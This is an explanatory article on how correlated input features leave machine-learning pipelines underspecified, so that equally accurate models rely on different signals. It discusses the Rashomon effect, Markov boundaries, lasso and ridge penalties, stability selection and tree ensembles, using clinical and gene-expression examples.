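# Underspecification in predictive models caused by correlated input features

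## What underspecification is and how correlated inputs produce it

In machine learning, underspecification means that a training procedure could return many models that test equally well but differ in ways the test does not measure. It is common when several inputs carry nearly the same information about an outcome, as they often do in medical and genetic data. One model may rely mainly on one input and a second model on another, and their test scores will match. The difference appears when someone applies the models to data in which the inputs are no longer correlated.

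Suppose a hospital wants early warning of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that is common among inpatients. Its engineers build two models from the same patient records. The first estimates risk mainly from blood values, especially creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. The second relies mainly on the hour at which staff drew the blood. Most patients have their creatinine measured once, in the morning, while patients who worry the doctors have extra samples taken at other hours, so samples taken at unusual hours are associated with higher risk. The two models score the same on past records. Then the hospital reorganises its ward rounds, and the second model begins to miss cases while the first performs as well as before.

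The example's clean split between relying on blood tests and relying on timing simplifies a real experiment. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained kidney-injury models that had similar scores and found that they relied on timing to different degrees.

### Training and testing a model

A predictive model is a formula that uses facts about a case, called features, to predict an outcome, called the label. A feature might be a creatinine level, an hour of the day, or the activity of a gene. A developer first picks a family of candidate formulas, such as all weighted sums of the features or all neural networks of a certain shape. The developer then trains the model by searching that family for weights that make the average error small on records with known labels.

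Low error on the training records is weak evidence that a model will do well on new ones, because a formula with enough adjustable weights can fit chance patterns in the records as well as real regularities. The usual remedy is to set some records aside before training and measure the error on those. Because these records are chosen at random, they come from the same source as the rest, which makes the measurement an in-distribution test. It gives a fair estimate of how the model will do on new patients from the same hospital under the same routine, but no guarantee of how it will do at other hospitals or under other routines.

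Developers also use regularisation, a penalty added during training that usually favours models with smaller or fewer weights. Regularisation makes a model less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. It can also determine which of two formulas is selected when both fit equally well, but that selection depends on the size or number of the weights, which may be unrelated to whether a feature is a cause of the disease or a by-product of the rota.

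### The definition

D'Amour and colleagues apply the word "underspecified" to the whole pipeline, which consists of the data, the family of formulas F, the training method and the held-out test. The pipeline is underspecified if it could return many formulas f whose expected error R(f) on data from the training source is about equally low. They call the set of these near-optimal formulas F*.

A large F* is harmless if its members behave alike wherever people use them. If they would behave differently on data from outside the training distribution, a pipeline that selects only for in-distribution accuracy will return what D'Amour and colleagues call an "arbitrarily chosen predictor from this class". F* may contain a predictor with all the properties its users want, but nothing ensures that training will select it.

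"Arbitrarily" here means that the choice depends on things unrelated to the users' needs, such as the random seed (the number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order in which it processes the data). The choice can be arbitrary in this sense even though training methods strongly favor some members of F* over others. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), written for a general audience, describes underspecification as a gap between the requirements that practitioners have in mind and those that the pipeline enforces.

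Correlated inputs produce underspecification by allowing models that weight those inputs differently to make nearly the same predictions. A signal here means any feature, or group of features, that a model can use to predict the outcome. If high creatinine and odd-hour sampling nearly always occur together, a developer can shift weight from one signal to the other and the predictions will barely change on the training or held-out records. D'Amour and colleagues compare underspecification to a system of equations with fewer independent equations than unknowns. For example, a + b = 10 has a solution for every value of a, and repeating the equation does not narrow the choice. Similarly, adding records in which the two signals agree does little to determine their weights. It would help to have records of patients with failing kidneys sampled only on the morning round, or healthy patients sampled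 at three in the morning, but the data contain few of them.

### Two ways to end up with the wrong signal

The intended signal is the one users want a model to rely on. A proxy is a feature that predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with another signal. Models can rely on proxies for two different reasons, and the remedy depends on which reason applies.

In a structural failure, the best model on the training distribution has to use the proxy. D'Amour and colleagues cite a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have used information that was absent from the photograph, so the ink gave the network information it could not get from the skin, and a network that ignored the ink would have scored worse on the test. In use there would be no ink, because the network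 is supposed to contribute to the judgement that leads doctors to draw it. Retraining with another seed does not fix this kind of problem, which requires either changing the data or accepting a lower score.

In an underspecified failure, there is a model that uses the intended signal and scores just as well, but nothing in the pipeline selects it. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives the example of photographs in which birds appear in nature and cars appear in cities. Either the object's shape or the background is often enough to predict the label. In principle, users can therefore have a model that relies on shape without losing accuracy on such photographs, and that model will also recognise a bird in a street.

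One way to distinguish a structural cause from underspecification is to train the same model several times with different seeds. If the cause is structural, the copies should all fail in roughly the same way; if the pipeline is underspecified, they may fail in different ways. Different failures are good evidence of underspecification, but similar failures are much weaker evidence against it, because a training method that learns backgrounds more easily than shapes could produce a background-based model every time, even if an equally accurate shape-based model exists. D'Amour and colleagues therefore treat their own seed experiments as a conservative indicator that will miss some underspecification.

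The two failures are also harder to tell apart in practice than in theory, because few proxies are perfectly redundant. For instance, kidney function varies over the day, so the hour of a blood sample carries a little information about physiology along with a lot about hospital routine. The most accurate model would then make some use of the hour, and whether that reliance counts as structural or underspecified depends on how large a loss of accuracy one is willing to ignore. For kidney injury there may be no loss, because in a preliminary run by D'Amour and colleagues, a model trained without the timestamp matched the test performance of the others.

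### The intended signal depends on the purpose

According to D'Amour and colleagues, whether reliance on laboratory ordering patterns causes trouble depends on how stable those patterns are where the model is used. A hospital that uses a kidney model only on its own wards, and keeps its sampling routine fixed, may do well with one that relies on a proxy such as the time of day. Blood values are a better basis for a model meant for many sites, because physiology is more consistent between hospitals than sampling routines are. A tool that forecasts the laboratory's workload should model the routine itself.

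The same applies to image recognition. It is sensible to recognise birds by shape and ignore colour, but Teney and colleagues point out that the opposite priority would make sense for traffic signs. This is knowledge about the task, which the training data may not contain.

Somebody therefore has to state what the model should do beyond scoring well, and then check it. A stress test is an evaluation on data chosen or altered to show which signal a model uses. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

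- A stratified evaluation compares performance across subgroups of the test data, such as patients with different skin types.
- A shifted evaluation measures performance on data that differ from the training data in a specific way, such as images from a new type of camera.
- A contrastive evaluation alters individual inputs, for example by moving a patient's records to another time of day, and checks whether the predictions change when they should not.

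### From the Rashomon effect to underspecification

Statisticians knew that data can support several models equally well long before anyone called this underspecification. Breiman (2001) quoted a 1989 textbook that made the point and gave the phenomenon its best-known name, the "Rashomon Effect", after the Japanese film in which four witnesses agree on the facts of an incident but give very different accounts of it. His main example was choosing the best five-variable linear equation when 30 variables are available. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and generally many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman wrote out three hypothetical equations of this kind, built from largely different variables, and asked which was better, given that each led to a different conclusion about which variables mattered. He also ran a small neural network 100 times on simple data, changing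 only the starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

Breiman worried about explanation, because a scientist who identifies the important variables from one good model may get a different list from another. Later writers used the term "Rashomon set" for all the models in a class whose error is within a stated tolerance of the best model's error.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines predictive multiplicity as the case where competing models of nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same individual. On COMPAS, a public dataset about criminal reoffending, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one disagreed with it about more than 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one competing model disagreed with the best. Models can also agree on every yes-or-no prediction but estimate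 very different risks. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) illustrates this with two models that classify everyone identically, though one puts a certain person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%.

The paper by D'Amour and colleagues shifted attention to how models behave outside the training distribution. Teney and colleagues treat the Rashomon effect as nearly synonymous with underspecification, except that it excludes out-of-distribution data. They also limit predictive multiplicity to conflicting predictions on in-distribution data. Some authors use "underspecification" to mean little more than variation between random seeds.

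Correlated inputs can produce a Rashomon effect without predictive multiplicity. Marx and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers that agree on every training point and differ only in how much importance they give to each of two features. Perfectly correlated inputs would produce this situation. No patient at the original hospital would get conflicting predictions, and the disagreement would stay hidden until the correlation broke. With imperfect correlation, conflicts appear earlier, in patients whose two signals diverge. The number of good models also does not determine how much they disagree. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained batches of 100 networks while varying one source of randomness at a time. Varying the starting weights often left fewer near-optimal networks than varying the order of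 the data, yet those networks disagreed more about individual cases.

### Other causes

Correlated inputs are only one source of underspecification. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, lists finite samples, noise, unobserved variables and the limits of training algorithms among the causes. In a small example from Marx and colleagues, the two features are uncorrelated. Both are yes-or-no features, and each of their four combinations has 25 cases, for 100 in total. The label is positive when exactly one feature is present. Four different linear rules each get 75 cases right, the most any linear rule can, and any two of them disagree on 50 cases.

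D'Amour and colleagues give another example, a simulated epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 and a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. Under the standard equations, though, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 30% with the first pair and under 5% with the second.

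In large experiments, it is hard to separate the causes of disagreement between models. Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, trained forecasting models of 19 designs on 11 datasets and kept those with nearly the best accuracy. On average, at 80% of the forecast steps, at least one of these models predicted a rise while another predicted a fall. The models differed in design, random seed, settings and sometimes inputs, so we can't tell from this result how much of the disagreement came from correlated features.

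The cause of underspecification determines what would help. The epidemic forecast improves as later case counts come in, and a richer family of formulas would solve the 100-case puzzle. Neither remedy works for two features that always move together, because more records from the same source contain the same correlation, and a richer family only adds more formulas that can rely on it.

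## Why the data cannot tell correlated signals apart

For models that predict with a weighted sum of features, it is possible to calculate exactly how much accuracy is lost by moving weight between two correlated features, and from that, how many records are needed to detect the loss. That number is often large, and in some cases no number of records is enough because two different sets of features carry exactly the same information about the outcome.

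### The cost of moving weight between features

Suppose each record contains a list of features x and an outcome y, all expressed as deviations from their averages. A linear model predicts wᵀx, the sum of each feature times its weight. Let w be the weights that minimize the expected squared error, and let e = y − wᵀx be the remaining error. Then e is uncorrelated with every feature, because if it were correlated with one, a small change to that feature's weight would lower the expected squared error.

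Now change the weights by Δ. The error becomes e − Δᵀx, and its square is e² − 2e(Δᵀx) + (Δᵀx)². The middle term averages to zero because e is uncorrelated with the features. The last term averages to ΔᵀΣΔ, where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of features varies together. So:

expected squared error = lowest possible error + ΔᵀΣΔ

The added term is the average squared change in the predictions. A large change to the weights therefore adds little to the loss if it barely changes the predictions for this population.

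Take a linear model with two features that have variance 1 and correlation ρ. Starting from the best-fitting weights, moving weight δ from one feature to the other gives Δ = (−δ, δ) and raises the mean squared error by δ² + δ² − 2ρδ², or 2δ²(1 − ρ). Adding δ to both weights raises it by 2δ²(1 + ρ). At a correlation of 0.99, the increases are 0.02δ² and 3.98δ², so changing the total weight raises the error about 200 times as much as changing its split between the features. On a plot of error against the two weights, the models with low error lie along the floor of a long, narrow valley.

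A similar relation holds for nonlinear models. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) shows that replacing a fully informative set of features with another set raises the lowest achievable squared error by the average squared difference between the best predictions from the two sets.

### A worked example

Let the outcome be y = x1 + noise, where x1 is the intended signal and the noise has variance 1. The second feature, x2, is a proxy that has no effect on y but has a correlation of 0.99 with x1. The table gives the expected squared error of five models, first on data like the training data and then in a deployment where the correlation has fallen to 0.

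| Model | Error at correlation 0.99 | Error at correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 | 1.005 | 1.50 |
| 0.99·x2 (the best model using only x2) | 1.02 | 2.98 |
| 2·x1 − x2 | 1.02 | 3.00 |
| always predict the average | 2.00 | 2.00 |

On the original data, the best model that uses only the proxy is 2% worse than the model that uses only the cause. In deployment, the proxy-only model's error nearly triples, and it does worse than a model that ignores both features. The fourth model uses the cause, with twice the correct weight, but does just as badly because it subtracts the proxy.

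If we accept any model within 1% of the lowest error, the resulting Rashomon set contains very different formulas. When the two weights add up to 1, the weight on x1 can be anything from 0.29 to 1.71. The total varies much less, from about 0.9 to 1.1 when any difference from 1 is split equally between the two weights.

The two single-feature models also give similar predictions for individuals. The difference between their predictions has a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 1 for the noise in the outcome. A case with x1 = 1 and x2 = −1 would easily distinguish the models, but a difference of 2 between x1 and x2 is 14 standard deviations. No realistic sample contains such a case unless someone deliberately finds or creates one.

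### How many records it takes

At a correlation of 0.99, the best weights are still unique, so they can be estimated accurately with enough data. The standard error of a coefficient measures how far an estimate typically is from the true value. For two features with variance 1, it is approximately σ/√(n(1 − ρ²)), where n is the number of records, σ² is the noise variance and ρ is the correlation between the features. In the worked example with 1,000 records, the standard error is about 0.22, compared with 0.03 if the features were uncorrelated. Reducing it to 0.03 takes about 50,000 records at a correlation of 0.99 and about 500,000 at 0.999. At a correlation of exactly 1, the formula divides by zero, and the weights have no unique solution.

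Error on held-out data barely reflects this imprecision. Wan and colleagues give a formula for the average extra error that ordinary least squares (the standard method of fitting a linear model) incurs by estimating its weights from a sample. If the features are normally distributed and the linear model is correct, the extra error is σ²p/(n − p − 1), where p is the number of features. It does not depend on how correlated the features are. Correlation makes the weights less precise, but in directions where changing them has almost no effect on the error.

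Prediction error rises when the correlation breaks. In the worked example, least squares models fitted with both features to 100 records have an expected error of about 1.02 on data with the same correlation as the training data, and about 2.04 when the correlation is 0. With 1,000 records, the errors are 1.002 and 1.10. At that size the fitted models depend mostly on x1, so including both features in a correctly specified linear model works fairly well.

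Choosing between finished models is harder if their developers test them on separate data. Suppose one team has the x1 model, another has the x2 model, and all variables are normally distributed. If both teams use the same test records, about 800 records are enough for the difference of 0.02 to be twice its standard error. If each team uses its own test set, each needs about 40,000 records, because the sampling error no longer cancels out when the scores are compared.

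All this assumes that x1 is recorded perfectly. Suppose instead that the instrument for x1 adds an error with variance 0.02, or 2% of the feature's own variance, while x2 is recorded exactly. The best linear weights on the recorded values are then about 0.50 each. These are not the causal weights, and a larger sample would only estimate them more precisely. The proxy, x2, gets half the weight because it helps correct the instrument's error, so this is a structural failure rather than underspecification.

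### When no number of records is enough

A Markov boundary is a set of features such that, once you know their values, the other features tell you nothing more about the outcome, and no smaller subset achieves this. In the worked example, the boundary is {x1}. The set {x2} does not qualify because adding x1 would still slightly improve the prediction.

In a causal diagram, the usual boundary consists of the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. A model built on the boundary may therefore rely partly on a disease's effects, as a kidney model does when it uses creatinine. Wan and colleagues prove that the boundary is the only minimal set that predicts as well as all the features together, under assumptions that include every combination of feature values having a positive probability density.

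A unique boundary can still be hard to find. Wan and colleagues generated 3,450 artificial prediction tasks with 1,000 records each and ran three standard discovery algorithms on them. On tasks with 200 features, the most reliable of the three had an average recovery score of 0.63, where 1 is perfect. Many sets other than the true boundary also predicted better than the full list of features, so good performance did not show that a set was the true boundary.

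The Markov boundary is not unique when two features can fully replace each other. In the simplest case, the features are exact copies, and either can be dropped but not both. Statnikov and Aliferis (2010), in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, constructed an example without copies, using three genes, A, B and C, and a disease status T. Gene A is a cause of the disease, and gene C is also directly connected to the disease in the pathway. Gene B is associated with the disease only through confounding. Both {A, C} and {B, C} are Markov boundaries of T, even with an infinite sample. An analyst whose software returns {B, C} has a model that predicts T as well as any other but omits the causal gene A.

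A and B in this example do not determine each other. Suppose both genes take the values 0, 1 and 2, and the disease is more common when A is 2 but equally common when A is 0 or 1. Suppose also that B is 2 exactly when A is 2, and is otherwise 0 or 1 at random. Either gene then provides all the information about the disease that the other could, although knowing that A is 0 does not reveal whether B is 0 or 1. If the three values of A are equally common, the correlation between A and B is only 0.75. No amount of data can separate these two genes, yet enough data can separate some features with a correlation of 0.99. Features can be separated only if they sometimes predict different outcomes, which here would require someone with one gene at 2 and the other at 0 or 1.

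Tran (2026), in *Recovering the Reduct Family and the Core from Random Samples*, studies these missing cases for problems where the features fully determine the label. In one example with three yes-or-no features, the label is positive only when the first feature is present and the other two are absent. Whenever the first feature is present, the second and third are either both present or both absent, so the first feature plus either of the others is enough to determine the label. A case with the first and second features but not the third would rule out one of these two sets, whatever its label, but the population contains no such case. Tran shows that if every combination of feature values occurs, only one minimal set of features determines the label.

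Sometimes the decisive cases exist but are rare. Tran constructs populations in which the number of records needed to recover every minimal set grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the probability of the rare case. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 records to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. The features that belong to every minimal set can be much easier to find, and once a sample shows that a feature is indispensable, more records cannot change that. But the full list of minimal sets can stay wrong until the rare case appears. Tran looked for this difference in difficulty in seven real datasets and found no meaningful instance, so it may be uncommon in practice. Clinical and genetic data also rarely meet the condition that the features fully determine the outcome.

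### Searching for every minimal set

Statnikov and Aliferis wanted to know how many such sets gene-expression data contain. They call a model that predicts disease from gene activity a molecular signature, and they prove that the signatures with the highest possible accuracy and no redundant genes are exactly the Markov boundaries. Their algorithm, TIE*, searches for all of them:

1. Run a standard discovery algorithm on the full data to find one boundary.
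2. Delete some of that boundary's genes from the data and run the algorithm again.
3. Keep the new set if it predicts as well as the original one.
4. Repeat with other deletions, including genes from newly found sets, until there is nothing left to try.

With the three genes above, the first run might return {A, C}. Deleting A then leads to {B, C}, which predicts equally well, so TIE* keeps it. Deleting C leaves no equally good set, so TIE* rejects the result. If a reduced dataset contains no equally good set, deleting more genes from it cannot produce one, so the search skips those deletions to save time, as *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* describes. The number of boundaries can still grow exponentially with the number of genes. On six real datasets with over 10,000 measurements per patient, TIE* finished within hours.

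Earlier methods would miss many of the sets because of how they search. One approach deletes every gene in the first signature before looking for the next, so it cannot find two signatures that share a gene. In a simulation with 72 known optimal signatures, it found one, while TIE* found all 72, both with 30 variables and with 1,000. Another approach collects signatures from random subsamples of the patients. It detects instability caused by small samples, but with a large enough dataset it may return the same signature every time, even if others are equally good.

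Statnikov and Aliferis then applied TIE* to resimulated data, which they generated from a known model designed to resemble real gene-expression measurements. This let them increase the sample from 300 to 30,000, far more than any hospital had collected. The number of signatures with the highest accuracy fell at first, but from 4,500 samples upwards it stayed between 160 and 644. Excluding signatures that contained other signatures left between 53 and 279.

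They conclude that multiplicity has two sources: small samples, whose effect disappears as the sample grows, and redundancy among the genes, which remains. The plateau is good evidence for this, but it can't prove that the remaining signatures are exactly equivalent. TIE* keeps any set whose accuracy it can't distinguish statistically from the best, and two genes with a correlation of 0.9999 might pass that test even with 30,000 samples. Anyone with a realistic budget faces the same problem whether the signatures are exactly or only nearly equivalent. A more serious limitation is that the result depends on how closely the simulation matches real biology.

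The true number of signatures is unknown in real data, but they could still check whether the signatures predicted accurately. For each of six pairs of cancer datasets, they selected signatures on one dataset and tested them on the other, which came from a different laboratory or a different type of gene chip. Signatures from TIE* had the best accuracy of any method in five of the six pairs. In the sixth, they fell short of the best by less than 0.009 in AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

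Some of the redundancy may be technical rather than biological. Statnikov and Aliferis list nine likely contributors, including chips that measure the same gene with several probes and data processing that artificially raises the correlations between genes. Adding patients would not remove this technical redundancy if the laboratory kept the same chip and processing. According to Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues (2013), the problem also extends beyond genes. In *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries*, they describe data with several boundaries as common in practice and test TIE* on 15 datasets from a range of fields.

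### The dispute over sample size

Other researchers had attributed the multiplicity mainly to small samples. Several groups had published gene lists for predicting cancer outcomes, but the lists shared very few genes. Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, calculated that a typical overlap of 50% between two breast cancer lists would require several thousand patients.

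*Ranking Under Uncertainty* (Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany, 2012), by the same three researchers, gives the reasoning in more general form. Each gene has a true correlation with survival, which one would find by measuring every patient in the population. A study of n patients measures this correlation with an error whose variance, on a suitable scale, is 1/(n − 3). The researchers rank the genes by measured correlation and keep the top 1%. With few patients, this list overlaps with the true top 1% no more than a random selection would. In six cancer datasets, the expected overlap reached about half only near 1,000 patients, while the studies had used a few hundred or fewer. The lists from two studies overlap less with each other than with the true list, because both contain errors, which is why the 2006 figure is higher.

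Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, checked the forecast by pooling eight breast-cancer datasets with 1,372 patients. Lists of 100 genes from random groups of 100 patients overlapped by 1.33% on average, and the overlap rose to 16.56% with groups of 600. Kim considers this a good match with the forecast of 20% for 500 to 800 patients. The overlap at 600 may be slightly inflated, since two random groups of that size from this pool share over 40% of their patients. Predictions converged with far fewer patients than gene lists did. Models trained on different samples of 300 patients agreed on about 95% of their predictions.

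Statnikov and Aliferis present their resimulated data as evidence against the model of Ein-Dor and colleagues, but the two groups are largely asking different questions. Ein-Dor and colleagues ask whether two studies would name the same top genes. Their model ranks genes one at a time by correlation with the outcome, so there is a single true list, and large samples will recover it. Statnikov and Aliferis ask how many different sets of genes would predict equally well. Both groups can be right, because with 100,000 patients every laboratory might publish the same ranking even though hundreds of other gene sets could be just as accurate.

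Sample size is a good explanation for why published lists differed so much, and Kim's results support it. But even if every study produced the same list, the genes on it might not be causes. In the three-gene example, a large study would rank A and B in the same order every time, but the order would depend on how strongly each gene correlates with the disease, and a confounded gene can correlate strongly. The ranking model also omits part of what makes genes interchangeable, because it treats the measurement errors of different genes as independent. Zuk and colleagues leave correlated errors to future work.

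### When correlation helps accuracy

A feature can improve a prediction even when it is correlated with another feature. In *Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models*, Sabroso-Lasa, Esteban and colleagues (2026) work out how the correlation between two medical markers affects what the second adds to the first. They measure accuracy by the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it.

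Suppose that both markers are normally distributed with variance 1, and that their averages are higher in patients than in healthy people by μ1 and μ2. If the correlation ρ is the same in both groups, the best weighted sum has an AUC of

Φ(√((μ1² + μ2² − 2ρμ1μ2) / (2 − 2ρ²)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take two markers that each have an AUC of 0.70 alone. Together they reach 0.77 if they are uncorrelated, 0.73 at a correlation of 0.5, and 0.70 at 0.99, where the second adds practically nothing. At a correlation of −0.5 they reach 0.85. Negative correlation helps because errors in one marker tend to offset errors in the other.

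In Sabroso-Lasa and colleagues' formula for markers of unequal strength, the weaker marker adds nothing when ρ = μ2/μ1, which is a correlation of about 0.41 for markers with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.70. They describe independence as the least favourable case, but under their formula that is true only if the weaker marker is useless by itself. When ρ = μ2/μ1, the weaker marker is a pure proxy, meaning that its association with the outcome is only what its correlation with the stronger marker would produce. The feature x2 in the worked example is a pure proxy because its covariance with the outcome, 0.99, equals its correlation with x1 times the covariance of x1 with the outcome.

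Above that point, accuracy rises again. At a correlation of 0.9, the same two markers have a combined AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.90 for the stronger one alone. The best formula subtracts the weaker marker because that marker mostly measures variation that both share and that is unrelated to the disease. If the correlation fell to 0 after deployment, the formula's AUC would drop to about 0.76, and doctors would have done better with the stronger marker alone. No test on the original population would show a benefit from dropping the weaker marker, so this too is a structural failure.

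Real markers follow these formulas only roughly. Sabroso-Lasa and colleagues tested pairs of markers from 1,934 fat-related molecules in the blood of 44 people with pancreatic cancer and 38 without. Negative correlations gave the larger gains when the first marker's distribution was fairly symmetrical, but the pattern was unclear when that distribution was strongly skewed, both in these data and in their simulations. With so many molecules and only 82 people, some of the apparent gains are probably due to chance. They also review a clearer case from earlier work, in which researchers looked for a marker to add to CA125, the standard blood test for ovarian cancer. Of 28 candidates, the most useful addition was negatively correlated with CA125 and had an AUC of only 0.598 alone, though others reached about 0.8.

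## How training settles on one signal

When two signals predict an outcome equally well, training still returns one set of weights, so something other than accuracy determines them. It may be a penalty on large weights, the order in which the algorithm considers the features, or how quickly it learns each one. Some of these factors lead to the same signal in every run, while with others the result depends on which patients were in the sample or on the random seed.

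### Penalties on the weights

Ridge regression and the lasso both fit a linear model by minimising the squared error plus a penalty. For weights β1 to βp, the two procedures minimise:

- **Ridge:** squared error + λ(β1² + … + βp²)
- **Lasso:** squared error + λ(|β1| + … + |βp|)

Suppose two features are exact copies and the best fit needs a total weight of 1. Ridge penalizes the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a number λ that sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is λ if all the weight is on one copy and (0.25 + 0.25)λ = 0.5λ if the weight is split equally, so ridge always splits it equally. The lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute weights instead, so the penalty is λ for both options and for every split in between, and there is no unique solution. Zou and Hastie (2005) prove in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* that this difference between ridge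 and the lasso holds with any number of other features in the model.

Zou and Hastie also proposed the elastic net, which combines the absolute-value and squared penalties. If two features have weights of the same sign and a correlation of ρ, the gap between their weights is at most √(2(1 − ρ))/λ2 times the sum of the absolute outcomes, where λ2 is the strength of the squared penalty. The gap therefore shrinks to zero as the features become identical. The absolute-value penalty can still set weights to exactly zero, so highly correlated features tend to enter or leave the model together. Zou and Hastie wanted this for gene-expression data, which often had thousands of genes and fewer than 100 samples. On such data, the lasso can select no more genes than there are samples, and it tends to keep only one gene from a correlated group.

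The table applies the penalties to the earlier example, in which x1 causes the outcome and x2 is a proxy with a correlation of 0.99. It assumes unlimited data and a strength of 0.1 for each penalty. The elastic net row leaves out a final rescaling step that Zou and Hastie use to undo some of the shrinkage.

| Penalty | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 | Error at correlation 0.99 | Error at correlation 0 |
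|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ridge | 0.52 | 0.43 | 1.01 | 1.41 |
| Elastic net | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1.01 | 1.42 |
| Lasso | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ridge gives the proxy nearly half the weight and reduces accuracy by less than 1%. Even with a penalty ten times weaker, the proxy would get a quarter of the weight. The lasso does well here only because the data are unlimited and x1 is recorded exactly. As the analyst lowers the lasso penalty from a very high value, the first feature to receive weight is the one most correlated with the outcome in the sample. That feature is the proxy in about a quarter of samples of 100 records and about 1% of samples of 1,000 records.

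Sometimes a larger sample can't settle which of two correlated features a model selects. In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) consider an outcome that depends on an unobserved variable and, slightly less, on an observed feature. The analyst also has two equally good measurements of the unobserved variable, each with a small error. They prove that in large samples the lasso almost always selects one of the two measurements first and the weaker feature second, and that each measurement has a close to even chance of being the one selected. The theorem covers a narrow case, but many statisticians had noticed the pattern without proving it.

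### When the lasso selects the wrong features

With three or more features, the lasso can also make the same mistake in every large sample. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, show that whether it finds the right features depends almost entirely on what they call the irrepresentable condition. Let S be the features that belong in the true model and N the irrelevant ones. The condition is

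|C_NS · C_SS⁻¹ · sign(β_S)| < 1 for every irrelevant feature,

where C_SS holds the correlations among the relevant features, C_NS holds the correlations between irrelevant and relevant ones, and sign(β_S) records whether each true weight is positive or negative. To check it for one irrelevant feature, predict that feature from the relevant ones by least squares. Then reverse the sign of every coefficient whose relevant feature has a negative true weight, and add up the coefficients. The total has to lie between −1 and 1.

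For one relevant and one irrelevant feature, the total is just their correlation. The condition therefore holds in the worked example, even at 0.99. Zhao and Yu's simplest failure has much weaker correlations. They generated two independent causes, x1 and x2, and a third feature that had no effect on the outcome:

x3 = ⅔x1 + ⅔x2 + ⅓ noise

When the true weights on x1 and x2 were 2 and 3, the total was 4/3 and the condition failed. The lasso selected x3 first and never dropped it. One unit of weight on x3 replaces two-thirds of a unit on each of x1 and x2, 4/3 units in all, so using x3 lowers the penalty. When the true weights were −2 and 3, the coefficients cancelled and the lasso dropped x3 at a suitable penalty.

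The correlation between x3 and each cause is only 0.67, so an analyst who looks for correlations near 1 would miss the problem. To see how common such failures might be, Zhao and Yu drew correlation matrices at random. With 32 features, the condition held in 83% of draws when 4 features were relevant and in 1.3% when 16 were. Real correlations are not random draws, but an analyst cannot check the condition without knowing which features are relevant.

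### Stability selection

A common response to the lasso's changing choices is stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010. The analyst runs the lasso on many random halves of the data, records how often it selects each feature, and keeps the features whose selection rate exceeds a threshold. This removes many features that the lasso selected by chance, but it can also remove near-duplicates that carry an important signal, a problem statisticians call vote splitting. In Faletto and Bien's theorem, each of the two good measurements has a selection rate near one half, while the rate for the weaker feature approaches 1.

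Faletto and Bien also simulated 200 records with ten measurements of one strong signal, ten weaker features and 80 irrelevant ones. Many of the weaker features had higher selection rates than the ten measurements, although any one of the measurements would have predicted better. Their remedy, cluster stability selection, counts how often the lasso selects at least one member of a correlated cluster. It then replaces the cluster with a weighted average of its members.

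The average works well if the members are repeated measurements of the same thing, because their errors partly cancel. If one member is a cause and another is a by-product of hospital routine, the average mixes the intended signal with the proxy. The analyst also has to supply or estimate the clusters, and *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) notes that the results depend heavily on that grouping.

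Nouraie, Smith and Muller (2025), in *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation*, instead remove the correlation before selecting features. They rank the features by predictive power, subtract from each one whatever the features ahead of it already explain, and run stability selection on what is left. In a toy example, they made one feature 0.8 times another and ran the lasso with the two in either order, and each time it selected whichever came first. Decorrelation thus makes selection more stable by using the ranking to choose between correlated features. They prove that the irrepresentable condition holds after decorrelation if every relevant feature ranks above the irrelevant ones correlated with it, but this ranking is hard to establish from data when the features are near-duplicates.

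### Decision trees

A decision tree predicts through a series of splits, each on a single feature. A random forest averages many trees, each built separately with some randomness in the records and features available to it. Near-duplicate features then divide the splits between them. In simulations in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023), stronger correlation among the informative features and their correlates reduced their share of the splits and increased the share that went to unrelated noise. A standard importance score grows with the number of splits, so it overstated the importance of the noise. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) describes how each feature in a correlated group gets a smaller score when the group is larger, even if the group as a whole is equally informative.

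Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the previous ones. According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), this favors whichever correlated feature the first tree happens to use. That tree removes part of the shared signal, and the feature it used then fits the remaining errors slightly better than its near-duplicates do, so later trees tend to choose it again.

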